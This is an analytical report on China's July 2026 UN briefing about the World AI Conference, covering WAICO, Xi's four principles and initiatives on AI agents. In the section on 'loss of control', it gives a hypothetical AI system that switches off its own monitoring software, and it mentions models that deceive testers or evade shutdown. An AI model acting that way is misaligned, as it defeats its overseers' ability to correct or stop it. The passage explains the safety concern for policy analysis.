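# China's UN briefing of 31 July 2026 on the outcomes of the World AI Conference

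## The background: China's AI diplomacy before the briefing

On 31 July 2026, China's permanent mission to the United Nations briefed delegates at UN headquarters in New York on the World AI Conference (WAIC), which had ended in Shanghai eleven days earlier. According to Xinhua's *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026), Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, presented the proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) that President Xi Jinping had made at the conference. They included a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and most public accounts of the briefing come from it or other Chinese state media.

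By then, China had been making such proposals for almost three years, from a list of principles in October 2023 to a treaty in July 2026.

### What a mission briefing is

A permanent mission is a country's embassy to the United Nations, headed by an ambassador called the permanent representative. The mission speaks and votes for its government in UN bodies, lobbies other delegations and submits papers. In a typical submission, China's mission used the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) to send the Secretary-General an AI initiative that Xi had announced five days earlier. This made a Chinese policy statement a numbered UN document, although no UN body had adopted it.

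Missions can also hold their own events inside UN headquarters under the rules in the UN's *Use of space at Headquarters in New York* (2019). A mission that books a room becomes the event's sponsor, and one of its officials must preside throughout. The mission vets the participant list and any information released about the event, pays the costs, and is solely responsible for the content. The UN Secretariat checks that the event is non-commercial and consistent with the organization's purposes, and it can take the room back if the General Assembly or another UN organ needs it.

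An official UN meeting, by contrast, is on the UN's calendar of conferences or has the General Assembly's approval, and member states can adopt texts there. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on AI, for instance, at a plenary meeting on 1 July 2024. Even a resolution like that is only a recommendation, in which the Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" governments but cannot compel them. A mission briefing carries even less weight, because delegates adopt nothing there, and a delegate who welcomes a proposal does not bind their government to it.

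### Fu Cong and the World AI Conference

Fu Cong had been presenting China's position on AI at the UN for two years before the briefing. In July 2024 he introduced the draft of resolution 78/311 in the General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). On 6 May 2025 he spoke at UN headquarters at an event held by the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of states that China had started. He said there that China would support a central role for the UN in governing AI (China Daily, 2025). The 2026 briefing was similar, but China had more to present.

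The World AI Conference has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018, according to Renmin University of China (2026). Much of it is a trade fair. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition, held from 17 to 20 July, drew more than 400,000 visitors and 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases.

The High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, a diplomatic gathering, runs alongside the fair. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives the official attendance as 102 "countries and international organizations", a total that does not show how many were countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended.

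Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in 2026. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, described his attendance as a sign of how strategically important AI now is to China. Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, had given the opening speech a year earlier.

### Why access to AI divides states

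Few countries can build a leading AI model. Training one takes huge numbers of specialized chips, the data centres and electricity to run them, and engineers who are scarce everywhere. American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading models, and American companies design the best chips. Most other countries can only rent or download what those companies choose to offer. In UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states noted with concern that the gap between countries was widening. They also noted that many developing countries lack the internet connections and trained people to use AI at all.

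China itself has difficulty getting chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China because it fears that they would strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in technology, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Li Qiang called the shortage of chips and computing power a bottleneck in his speech at the 2025 conference, and warned that monopolies and controls would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises".

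Chinese officials tend to treat these two complaints as one, but they are different. Ending the chip restrictions would help Chinese companies at once but do much less for a country without reliable power or enough engineers. China is also one of the few countries that the others depend on. Vaid notes that Chinese companies' models are gaining users around the world because they cost less than American ones. An offer to share AI with developing countries can therefore be both real help to them and good business for Chinese suppliers.

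The United States has shown little interest in global rules on AI, which leaves China more room to propose them. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, backed an appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and the Americans warned against "excessive regulation". Days before Li's speech that July, President Donald Trump announced a strategy of light regulation meant to secure American dominance in AI.

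### The proposals, from October 2023 to June 2026

Xi announced the first of China's proposals, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing summit for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In this set of principles, China asked that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, that governments test AI systems according to their level of risk, and that AI always remain under human control. China also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that fits the American chip restrictions, although the text names no country. China was cautious about institutions, supporting discussions "within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international body to govern AI.

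In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, which China had proposed. The Assembly asked governments and international organizations to do more for capacity-building in developing countries, meaning help that lets a country develop and use AI itself. The resolution lists training, technical advice, joint research laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse, among other forms of help. It does not cover military AI.

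In 2023 China had spoken of discussions at the UN about a possible AI institution. On 26 July 2025, opening that year's conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang went further and proposed a world AI cooperation organization, with Shanghai as its tentative seat. TechNode (2025) summarized its aims as strengthening the governance of AI, responding to the needs of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, among which China counts itself) and helping close the digital divide.

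The conference published a second document the same day, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). Most of its thirteen points are about spreading AI rather than restraining it. China called for more data centres, clean power and fast networks, for open-source software, for better training data, and for the use of AI in factories, farms, hospitals and government offices. Only the tenth point is devoted to safety. In it, China asked for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and a way to trace misuse.

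In the eleventh point, China called for taking the UN as the "main channel" for this work and for supporting two bodies that the UN was then setting up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026. In the twelfth point, China encouraged "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure with developing countries, set up joint laboratories, run training programmes and assemble datasets.

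China wants the UN to be what it calls the "main channel" for global AI governance, which goes further than what the General Assembly had agreed a year earlier. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation and called the UN's role in AI capacity-building important, but it did not give the UN the leading role in governing AI.

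The action plan contains no budget, deadline or numerical target. It also does not mention the organization that Li proposed on the day the plan was published, so the two texts leave unclear how the new body would relate to the "main channel".

Xi took up the idea himself on 1 November 2025, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. These were his first comments on it, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025). Reuters described the proposed organization as a body to govern AI that could set rules. The official English text of the speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), is softer. In it, Xi hoped that the organization would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He did not specify whether it would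 have the power to make rules or would only help countries cooperate on them.

China's last statement before the 2026 conference was a white paper by its State Council Information Office, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), which Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented in Beijing on 17 June 2026. Only a short passage concerns AI. The paper mainly explains the Global Governance Initiative, Xi's 2025 programme for reforming international institutions, and contrasts China's record with that of the United States, which it does not name. It accuses "a certain major power" of leaving international organizations and cutting off their funds, and "some countries" of waging tech wars and building "small yards with high walls", a reference to the US practice of tightly guarding a few key technologies.

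In the passage on AI, the office asked for a central role for the UN, more help for developing countries and human control over weapon systems at all times. It also listed what China had put forward so far, including an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan and an "AI+" initiative for international cooperation. The list mentioned the proposed organization without further detail, but Wang said more at the news conference. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, a China Daily report (Zhao, 2026), quoted him as saying that China was accelerating its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join.

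The white paper gave two different indications of how China saw new institutions. The office argued that the existing system needs reform but not wholesale replacement, and that countries should uphold it "instead of reinventing the wheel". But it also described with some pride a body that China had recently founded, the International Organization for Mediation, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong and helps states settle disputes. Thirty-three countries signed the organization's convention on 30 May 2025, the convention entered into force three months later, and the organization opened for work that October. This shows that China can get a new organization running less than five months after the signing. The office presented the organization as a complement to existing courts and arbitration.

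### From proposal to treaty

In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened, representatives of 29 states signed the treaty founding the AI organization, WAICO. Wang Yi signed for China. Some reports call the treaty a convention. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system. Guterres nevertheless attended the ceremony.

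The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts all 29 signatories as founding members because they signed. For a treaty of this kind, a signature normally shows that a government approves of the text and intends to join. The state agrees to be bound only later, by ratifying the treaty, usually after its parliament or another domestic body has consented. A founding member in China's sense may therefore not yet have taken on any of the duties of membership.

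The English wording of the slogan that went with the treaty was also new. In its 2023 initiative, China wrote of "developing AI for good". By July 2026, the official wording was that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good", as it appears in Botswana Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026). The Chinese phrase, *xiangshang xiangshan*, is literally "upward and toward the good" and means that AI should serve beneficial ends.

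## What was said at the briefing on 31 July 2026

China's permanent mission held the briefing two weeks after the Shanghai conference. It included speeches and a question-and-answer session. China Daily (2026), a state-run English-language newspaper whose reporter wrote from the United Nations, has the fullest account. Xinhua's Chinese-language report is only five paragraphs long.

### Who came

Both outlets report that representatives of more than 70 countries and international organizations attended. Xinhua introduces the figure with *ju jieshao*, a stock phrase in Chinese news for information supplied by the hosts or other officials, so it probably came from the mission. Like the attendance figure for Shanghai, it does not show how many were countries. Even if all of them were, they would be little more than a third of the UN's 193 member states.

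Neither outlet published a list of the delegations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States or its allies sent anyone to the New York briefing, or how many governments sent an ambassador rather than a junior diplomat. The organizers of the Shanghai conference did name their most senior guests, who included Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

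Only 29 states had signed the treaty founding WAICO, so most of the delegations Fu addressed, more than 40, must have represented either states that had not signed or international organizations.

### Fu Cong's presentation

According to China Daily, Fu began by describing the Shanghai conference as a place for dialogue and a way to help "innovation resources" for AI move between countries. Chinese officials use that term broadly, for technology, skilled people and investment. He said it was more important that the conference addressed the question of "how to ensure that artificial intelligence develops in ways that benefit all humanity".

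He then summarized Xi Jinping's opening speech as four observations about building a just and equitable system for governing AI: countries should pursue development driven by innovation, keep AI secure and under human control, promote "mutual learning among civilizations" and improve global governance.

Fu then turned to WAICO, calling its launch "China's concrete response to the aspirations of the Global South" and saying that all countries were welcome to take part. He told delegates that the organization would complement and reinforce the UN's work on AI, and listed its four areas as capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications of AI.

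None of the four involves writing rules that bind members. In this respect, Fu's list is closer to the official text of Xi's APEC speech than to Reuters' description of a body that could set rules. But the list is an ambassador's summary, and WAICO's powers depend on the treaty.

Fu went beyond the usual wording by calling the UN "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI globally. He said China was ready to coordinate policy with the UN, build links between institutions and work with it on practical projects. China Daily does not report that he named a UN office, a draft agreement or a date for any of this.

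Someone in the audience asked about regulation. Fu replied that governments have to avoid both making too many rules, which would "stifle innovation", and leaving companies entirely to themselves, which could put societies in danger. His first point is close to the American warning against "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit in 2025. His second is a case for some rules, but in the published account he did not specify which ones. Few governments would disagree with an answer this general, so it gives little idea of what China would accept in an international negotiation.

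### The UN's technology envoy and a member of its scientific panel

China Daily reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, praised the Shanghai conference as "qualitatively different" and as a significant step towards making AI capacity-building an international priority. Gill was the most senior UN official either outlet named.

Gill was more careful about institutions, saying that different initiatives should complement one another and that the UN should keep a central role. In the question-and-answer session he added, "I think the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance." Xinhua reported that he hoped WAICO would work closely with the UN. Neither outlet quotes him as endorsing the new organization.

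Gill also told delegates that Secretary-General António Guterres was focusing on AI capacity, safety and sustainability. Guterres had set out his priorities in Shanghai, and the text that UN India published lists capacity first and safety second. Under capacity, he asked for open models that countries can adapt, affordable computing power and training. He also called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success", referring to the many models that Chinese companies let anyone download and modify.

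Song Haitao, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also spoke. Xinhua reports that he shared his impressions of attending the conference, but does not quote him or say whether he spoke for the panel or for himself. China Daily does not mention him.

### Zambia and Pakistan

Delegates from Asia, Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean spoke, according to China Daily, which names only two of them.

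Moses Jeres, a counsellor and digital expert at Zambia's mission, said that computing power remained "the binding constraint" for most African countries. In economics, this means the shortage that must be eased before adding more of anything else can achieve much. Jeres argued that African countries have the ambition and talent but lack computing infrastructure, good data and comparable standards. He therefore called the commitments made in Shanghai on computing and standards "of real consequence".

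This differs somewhat from the General Assembly's view in 2024, when it counted a lack of trained people among the main obstacles. If Jeres is right, training courses will do little for countries that have nothing to run AI on. Computing power is also harder for China to provide than training. China has invested heavily in data centres and has ample electricity, as Dawn's *Shifting geopolitics of tech* points out, but it is short of the most advanced chips.

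Pakistan's permanent representative, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, called the founding of WAICO timely and significant, and said the results of the Shanghai meetings gave countries a clear framework for action. He also argued that, besides access to finished AI products, developing countries need data, computing capacity, models, tools and technical support so that they can build or adapt AI themselves.

A health ministry that subscribes to a foreign chatbot depends on the supplier to set the price, choose the languages and keep the service running. If the ministry instead has an open model, its own patient data and engineers who can retrain the model, it can adapt the model to local diseases and languages, and keep using it if the supplier withdraws. Ahmad was asking for this second kind of help, which costs a donor more but leaves the recipient less dependent on the donor.

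Both speakers came from countries that already work closely with China on AI. Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, had co-chaired a meeting on AI capacity-building with Fu at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Gill also spoke at that meeting. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, and its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, signed the agreement in Shanghai, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The speakers' approval is therefore weak evidence of what the wider UN membership thought. Their requests are more informative, because even friendly governments pressed for computing power and the means to build AI themselves.

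### How the press accounts differ

Xinhua and China Daily agree on the basic facts but chose very different material.

| Subject | Xinhua, in Chinese | China Daily, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Fu's summary of Xi's speech | Five themes: the governance system; people-centred AI "for the positive and for good"; narrowing the AI gap for the Global South; WAICO; support for UN processes | Four observations: innovation; security and human control; mutual learning among civilizations; better global governance |
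| The UN as "main channel" | Not mentioned | Quoted from Fu |
| WAICO and the UN | Gill's hope for close cooperation | Fu's statement that WAICO complements the UN; Gill's view that the UN should stay central |
| Song Haitao | Named, without his words | Not mentioned |
| Zambia and Pakistan | Not mentioned | Both named and quoted |
| Other delegates | Praise for Xi's proposals and for WAICO; hope of carrying out the initiatives together | Welcome for WAICO; calls to turn the initiatives into practical support |
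| Questions and answers | Not mentioned | Fu on regulation; Gill on the UN's role |

Xinhua's Chinese report is mainly about foreign approval of Xi's ideas. It attributes the praise to *ge fang*, "all parties", as if more than 70 delegations had all agreed. China Daily gives more space to points likely to matter to foreign diplomats, such as the assurance that WAICO would not displace the UN. The two outlets may have been writing for different audiences. According to China Daily, Fu presented security and human control as one of Xi's four observations, but Xinhua does not include them in its list of themes.

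Other Chinese coverage adds almost nothing. The text from the state broadcaster CCTV matches Xinhua's nearly word for word. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a report datelined Washington that opens much like Xinhua's. In its Japanese edition, *中国が国連で世界AI大会・AIグローバルガバナンスハイレベル会合のブリーフィングを開催* (2026) credits Xinhua and omits Gill and Song. The many Chinese reports therefore contain only two distinct accounts, both from state media.

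One account from outside China, News Makers' *Pakistan Stresses Inclusive Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a two-paragraph item on a Pakistani website. It relays Radio Pakistan, the national broadcaster, and covers only Ahmad. It confirms that he spoke and asked for access to data, computing capacity, models and expertise, and it adds his promise that Pakistan would keep working with China and other partners. But it calls the event "a United Nations briefing" and does not mention that China's mission organized it, so a reader could easily conclude that the UN itself had presented the results of the Shanghai conference.

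### Gaps in the public record

China's mission sometimes publishes its ambassador's remarks at such events, as it did for the 5 May meeting with *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026). No such text appears to be public for 31 July, nor does a UN recording or transcript, although the UN released a transcript of Guterres's speech in Shanghai. There also seems to be no account by a Western news organization or by a delegation outside WAICO.

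As a result, nobody outside the room can check the quotations against a full text or read them in context. The order of the speakers and the names of the people who asked questions are unknown. Neither Xinhua nor China Daily reports a critical question, such as one about Chinese influence over a body based in Shanghai or about who would pay for it. Delegates may have asked none, since diplomats at another country's briefing are often polite or already sympathetic. If they did ask one, Chinese state media would have had little reason to report it.

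Neither outlet mentions a new pledge, and that omission is better evidence. New funding or a new training programme would have reflected well on China, so both outlets would have had good reason to put it in the headline.

### New and repeated statements

Almost everything Fu told delegates was already public. Xi had given his speech on 17 July, and the next day Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin promoted it at the High-Level Meeting in Shanghai. Liu said Xi wanted countries to put people first and build a "just and equitable" system together, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

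China first described WAICO as an answer to the Global South in July 2025, when it proposed the organization. The invitation to all countries repeated one that Wang Yi made on 17 June, which Zhao reported. China had used the phrase "main channel" in its 2025 action plan, and its envoy in Vienna, Li Song, repeated it at an energy and climate forum in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

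Fu's answer on regulation also repeated a theme of the Shanghai conference. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) lists the balance between innovation and security as one of the main subjects discussed there. Dawn reports that China also made its offers of help to developing countries at the conference, including 5,000 training and seminar places and a plan for regional cooperation centres.

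Fu came closest to making a new offer by saying that China was ready for "institutional cooperation" with the UN. This could eventually lead to a formal agreement between WAICO and the UN, but it committed China to nothing specific. The briefing did add public responses from others. Gill told the delegates that the UN should remain the home of AI governance, and Zambia and Pakistan said which kinds of help they considered most useful.

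## Xi's four principles and how the briefing presented them

Fu took his four observations from the keynote Xi gave to open the Shanghai conference on 17 July. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), takes less than ten minutes to read. In it, Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the gap between countries widens. He answered with two slogans and four observations. His only numerical commitments for China are near the end, in a list of training places and other help for developing countries.

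### The two slogans

In the official English translation, Xi asked all countries to take a "people-centered approach" and to develop AI "for the positive and for good". The Chinese phrases are *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), literally "taking people as the root", and *xiangshang xiangshan* (向上向善). The newsletter Sinocism, which edited a machine translation of the speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), translated them as "putting people first" and "uplifting and good".

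Xi did not define "people-centred" AI or AI "for good". China came closest to defining them in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*). The initiative described people-centred AI as AI that serves the common well-being of humanity, provided that it protects the security of society and respects people's rights and interests. AI "for good" had to comply with applicable international law and with six values that China calls common to all humanity: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom.

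These descriptions do not settle who decides what is good for people, or what should happen when the conditions conflict. If a city's police used face recognition to identify everyone at a protest, the government could cite the 2023 initiative to call this people-centred because it protects the security of society, and the protesters could cite it to object that their freedom was being violated. Governments that disagree about surveillance or censorship can therefore all endorse the slogans, but nobody can use them to judge a particular AI system.

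### What the four observations ask of governments

**Openness and innovation.** Xi asked governments to encourage open source and to promote the use of AI in both old and new industries. They could do this by funding research or releasing public data, but he set no minimum and did not ask them to require companies to publish their models. Chinese companies were already publishing theirs. Ng and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that the start-up Moonshot timed the release of Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model, to coincide with the conference.

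Some specialists still found Xi's support for open source newsworthy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave two reasons in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. Training the best models is becoming so expensive that companies are tempted to keep them closed and charge for them, and releasing very capable models to everyone is becoming riskier. She thinks Beijing accepts these drawbacks for now because popular open models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That dependence is limited because a country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it may still need Chinese companies for updates, chips and technical support.

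**AI that is secure and under human control.** This is the most practical of the four principles. Xi called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Outsiders can check whether a government has set these up. He did not say what to monitor for, what would count as an emergency or whether countries should warn one another.

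In the same observation, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan describe this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and link it to American restrictions on technology exports. Xi offered no test for telling a reasonable security measure from an excessive one, so any government can call another's controls excessive while defending its own.

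**Mutual learning between civilizations.** Xi said AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures, and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. He named no measure for achieving this. A government could, for example, fund training data in its minority languages, because models perform worse in languages with little training text.

The principle also has a political side. In the 2023 initiative, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system and social order. A government could cite cultural diversity to protect a small language, or to block a foreign chatbot that criticizes its leaders. Johanna Costigan, editor-at-large at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would apply the principle against its own interests. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model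 on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to rely less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

**Better global governance.** Xi wanted countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree on a global framework "at an early date". He also asked them to help developing countries build capacity, to prevent a "new historical injustice". He did not set a deadline for the framework, name a forum for negotiating it, or say whether it should be binding. In 2023, China had already called for a framework based on broad consensus.

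Xi was also more reserved about the UN than Fu was two weeks later. Xi asked countries to recognize its "important role", but only Fu called it the "main channel". Fu's phrase was not new, but diplomats in New York heard a stronger commitment to the UN than Xi had made in Shanghai.

### What Fu carried over and what the reports leave out

According to China Daily, Fu kept all four headings in Xi's order. The press accounts leave out most of the detail under them, including two of Xi's most pointed remarks. He attacked the overstretching of national security and, near the end of the speech, urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

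Fu may have made both points without either outlet reporting them. The closest reported remark is his answer on regulation. China Daily paraphrased him as warning of "the dangers inherent in AI" if companies had free rein.

Chinese officials had begun shortening the speech on the day Xi gave it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' detailed summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the attack on overstretching but omits the line about loss of control. When a state television reporter asked the ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, about the speech, he mentioned neither (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). His list of the four observations is much like the one China Daily attributes to Fu. Routine shortening therefore explains the gaps at least as well as a decision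 to avoid controversy at the UN.

Fu avoided the grievance about "overstretching" at first, but soon raised much the same one in different words. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that on 23 September he told the UN Security Council that exclusive "small circles" in technology, and pressure on countries to take sides, were storing up dangers for global security.

| Text or speech | Human control | Inherent and secondary risks | "Overstretching" national security | "Loss of control" |
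|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's full speech, 17 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign ministry's summary, 17 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lin Jian's answer, 17 July | Only "controllable" | No | No | No |
| Fu on 31 July, in China Daily | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fu on 31 July, in Xinhua | No | No | No | No |
| Fu on 23 September, in Xinhua | For military AI | Yes | No, but he criticized "small circles" | No |

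### What Beijing means by control

Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", *kekong* (可控), but the term "loss of control", *shikong* (失控), is newer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, wrote in the DigiChina collection that Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, Xi had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, so raising the subject in a public speech was a further step.

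AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, a system told to cut a company's computing costs might switch off the software that monitors it. Arcesati sees a possible sign of concern about loss of control in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks", *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks would come from flaws in the model, and secondary ones from its use, such as fraud with cloned voices. Xi did not explain the distinction, and Arcesati doubts that the speech alone shows that China's leaders share the concerns of international safety researchers.

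Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group goes further and sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in a list of other topics, but Xi gave these risks a prominent place and had also discussed AI safety at length at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks officials considered the dangers of the most capable models remote while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, she argues, the dangers are nearer, and China also has to reassure foreign customers. She does not claim the change is sincere, and she notes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

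The main reason for caution is that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Arcesati points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the ambiguity because it means both "safety" and "security". The official translation has Xi asking how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, while Sinocism translates the word as "safety". Arcesati also cites an essay in the party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, which suggests a still broader meaning of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power as they come to rely on AI.

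These meanings are compatible, since a regulator can worry about both a chatbot that criticizes the party and a system that resists being switched off. The tests Chinese regulators require would show which worry matters more to them. Requiring developers to check whether a model deceives its testers or evades shutdown, and to delay its release if it does, would support Lu's reading, while testing mainly for banned political content would support the narrower, political one. Schaefer expects China to expand testing before release and tighten the rules on what companies may publish, but more testing would not settle the question unless outsiders could see what the tests covered.

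In July, media reported that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. That would be harder to interpret because, as Arcesati observed, it could come from fear of dangerous AI or simply from fear of leaking know-how. Faster growth in technical safety research would be better evidence. So would China's conduct in the AI dialogue with the United States, which Ng and Chan report it agreed to hold after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. If China offered to exchange reports of AI systems that had escaped their operators' control, political censorship could hardly be the motive.

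For now, the speech is good evidence that concern about losing control of AI has reached China's top leader, but weak evidence that this concern drives policy. The phrase about losing control doesn't appear in the ministry's two summaries from that day or in the reports of Fu's speeches.

### The Chair's Statement

China also issued a fifteen-point Chair's Statement in Shanghai. The host of a meeting uses this form to publish conclusions without negotiating a text that every delegation must approve. The host speaks only for itself, even in phrases such as "the Conference stressed".

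Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) is dated 17 July, the opening day of a conference that lasted until 20 July, so the text depended little on the discussions. Some governments may have commented on a draft beforehand, but the full text, which Jiemian also published, names only leaders who attended, and no government that endorsed it. The official attendance figure is therefore not a count of supporters. The foreign ministry wrote that the foreign leaders who spoke at the opening "echoed" Xi's proposals, but that is China's description of four speeches, one of them by Guterres.

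Other hosts have obtained agreed texts. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries adopted a declaration on AI, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. China itself obtained an agreed text when it hosted an APEC forum in Chengdu, a week after the Shanghai opening. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) is in the name of the member economies. But those economies have decades of practice in drafting texts together, and agreement would have been harder to get from the larger and more varied group in Shanghai.

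Much of the statement repeats Xi's speech, with some additions:

- Leading AI companies should develop their models with prudence, build in safeguards and release their most advanced models safely. China warned that such models could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport.
- AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, should have clear limits on what they may decide and do. People should be able to trace what they did and receive warnings of risks.
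- Countries should set up global crisis management for the misuse of AI by terrorists and organized criminals.
- Countries should consider international trade rules for AI, and recognize one another's technical standards.

The request to companies is unusual because most of China's proposals address governments. It applies equally to Chinese and American developers, though China proposed no way to check whether they complied. The request and the limits on agents offer some support for Lu's reading, since both concern how AI systems behave rather than what people may publish.

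The statement is milder than the speech on two subjects. It encourages open source only "in a responsible manner" and with respect for companies' own choices, so a company could keep its best model closed. It also omits the speech's attack on "overstretching" and instead calls for stable supply chains and fair competition, which more of the guests could accept.

Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai and secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, sees the fifteen points as a new framework for global AI governance, according to the centre's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026). Xinhua published his article. The points cover a wide range of subjects, but China assigned none of them to an institution and set no deadlines.

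### The initiative on AI agents

On the opening day in Shanghai, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, presented a separate proposal on how AI agents from different companies and countries should work together. China had set domestic rules for agents in May, in a policy the regulator issued with the economic planning and industry ministries, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). In Sinocism's translation, the policy defines agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

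The full text, in The Beijing News' *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), has three aims: mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability. When a traveller's agent books a flight through an airline's agent in another country, trust means that each can verify the other's identity, interconnection means that they have a common way to exchange messages, and interoperability means that they understand terms such as "refundable ticket" in the same way. Ou Zhonghong, a computer scientist in Beijing, said in CCTV's *未来全球智能体如何建设良好生态？* (2026) that trust has to come first because a malicious agent that got into such a network could spread false information and unauthorized commands to factories, hospitals and banks.

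The regulator asked countries to invest in ways of identifying agents, write open and non-discriminatory international standards, and build shared infrastructure. It also called for safety rules covering an agent's whole life cycle, cross-border data flows that respect each country's laws, and money, tools and training for developing countries. Of these proposals, the standards could have the largest commercial effect. If agents everywhere used them, a small company could compete without joining a large platform, and companies whose technology already fitted them would have a head start.

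The regulator wants groups of agents to move from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous coordination", which may conflict with Xi's emphasis on control. Agents could coordinate by themselves within limits set by people, but the text does not specify those limits or who could stop a group of agents that went wrong. It refers only to a "safety bottom line" and a "red line of human dignity". CCTV credited the initiative with principles for tracing agents' behaviour and assigning liability. Neither is in the published text, though tracing appears in the Chair's Statement.

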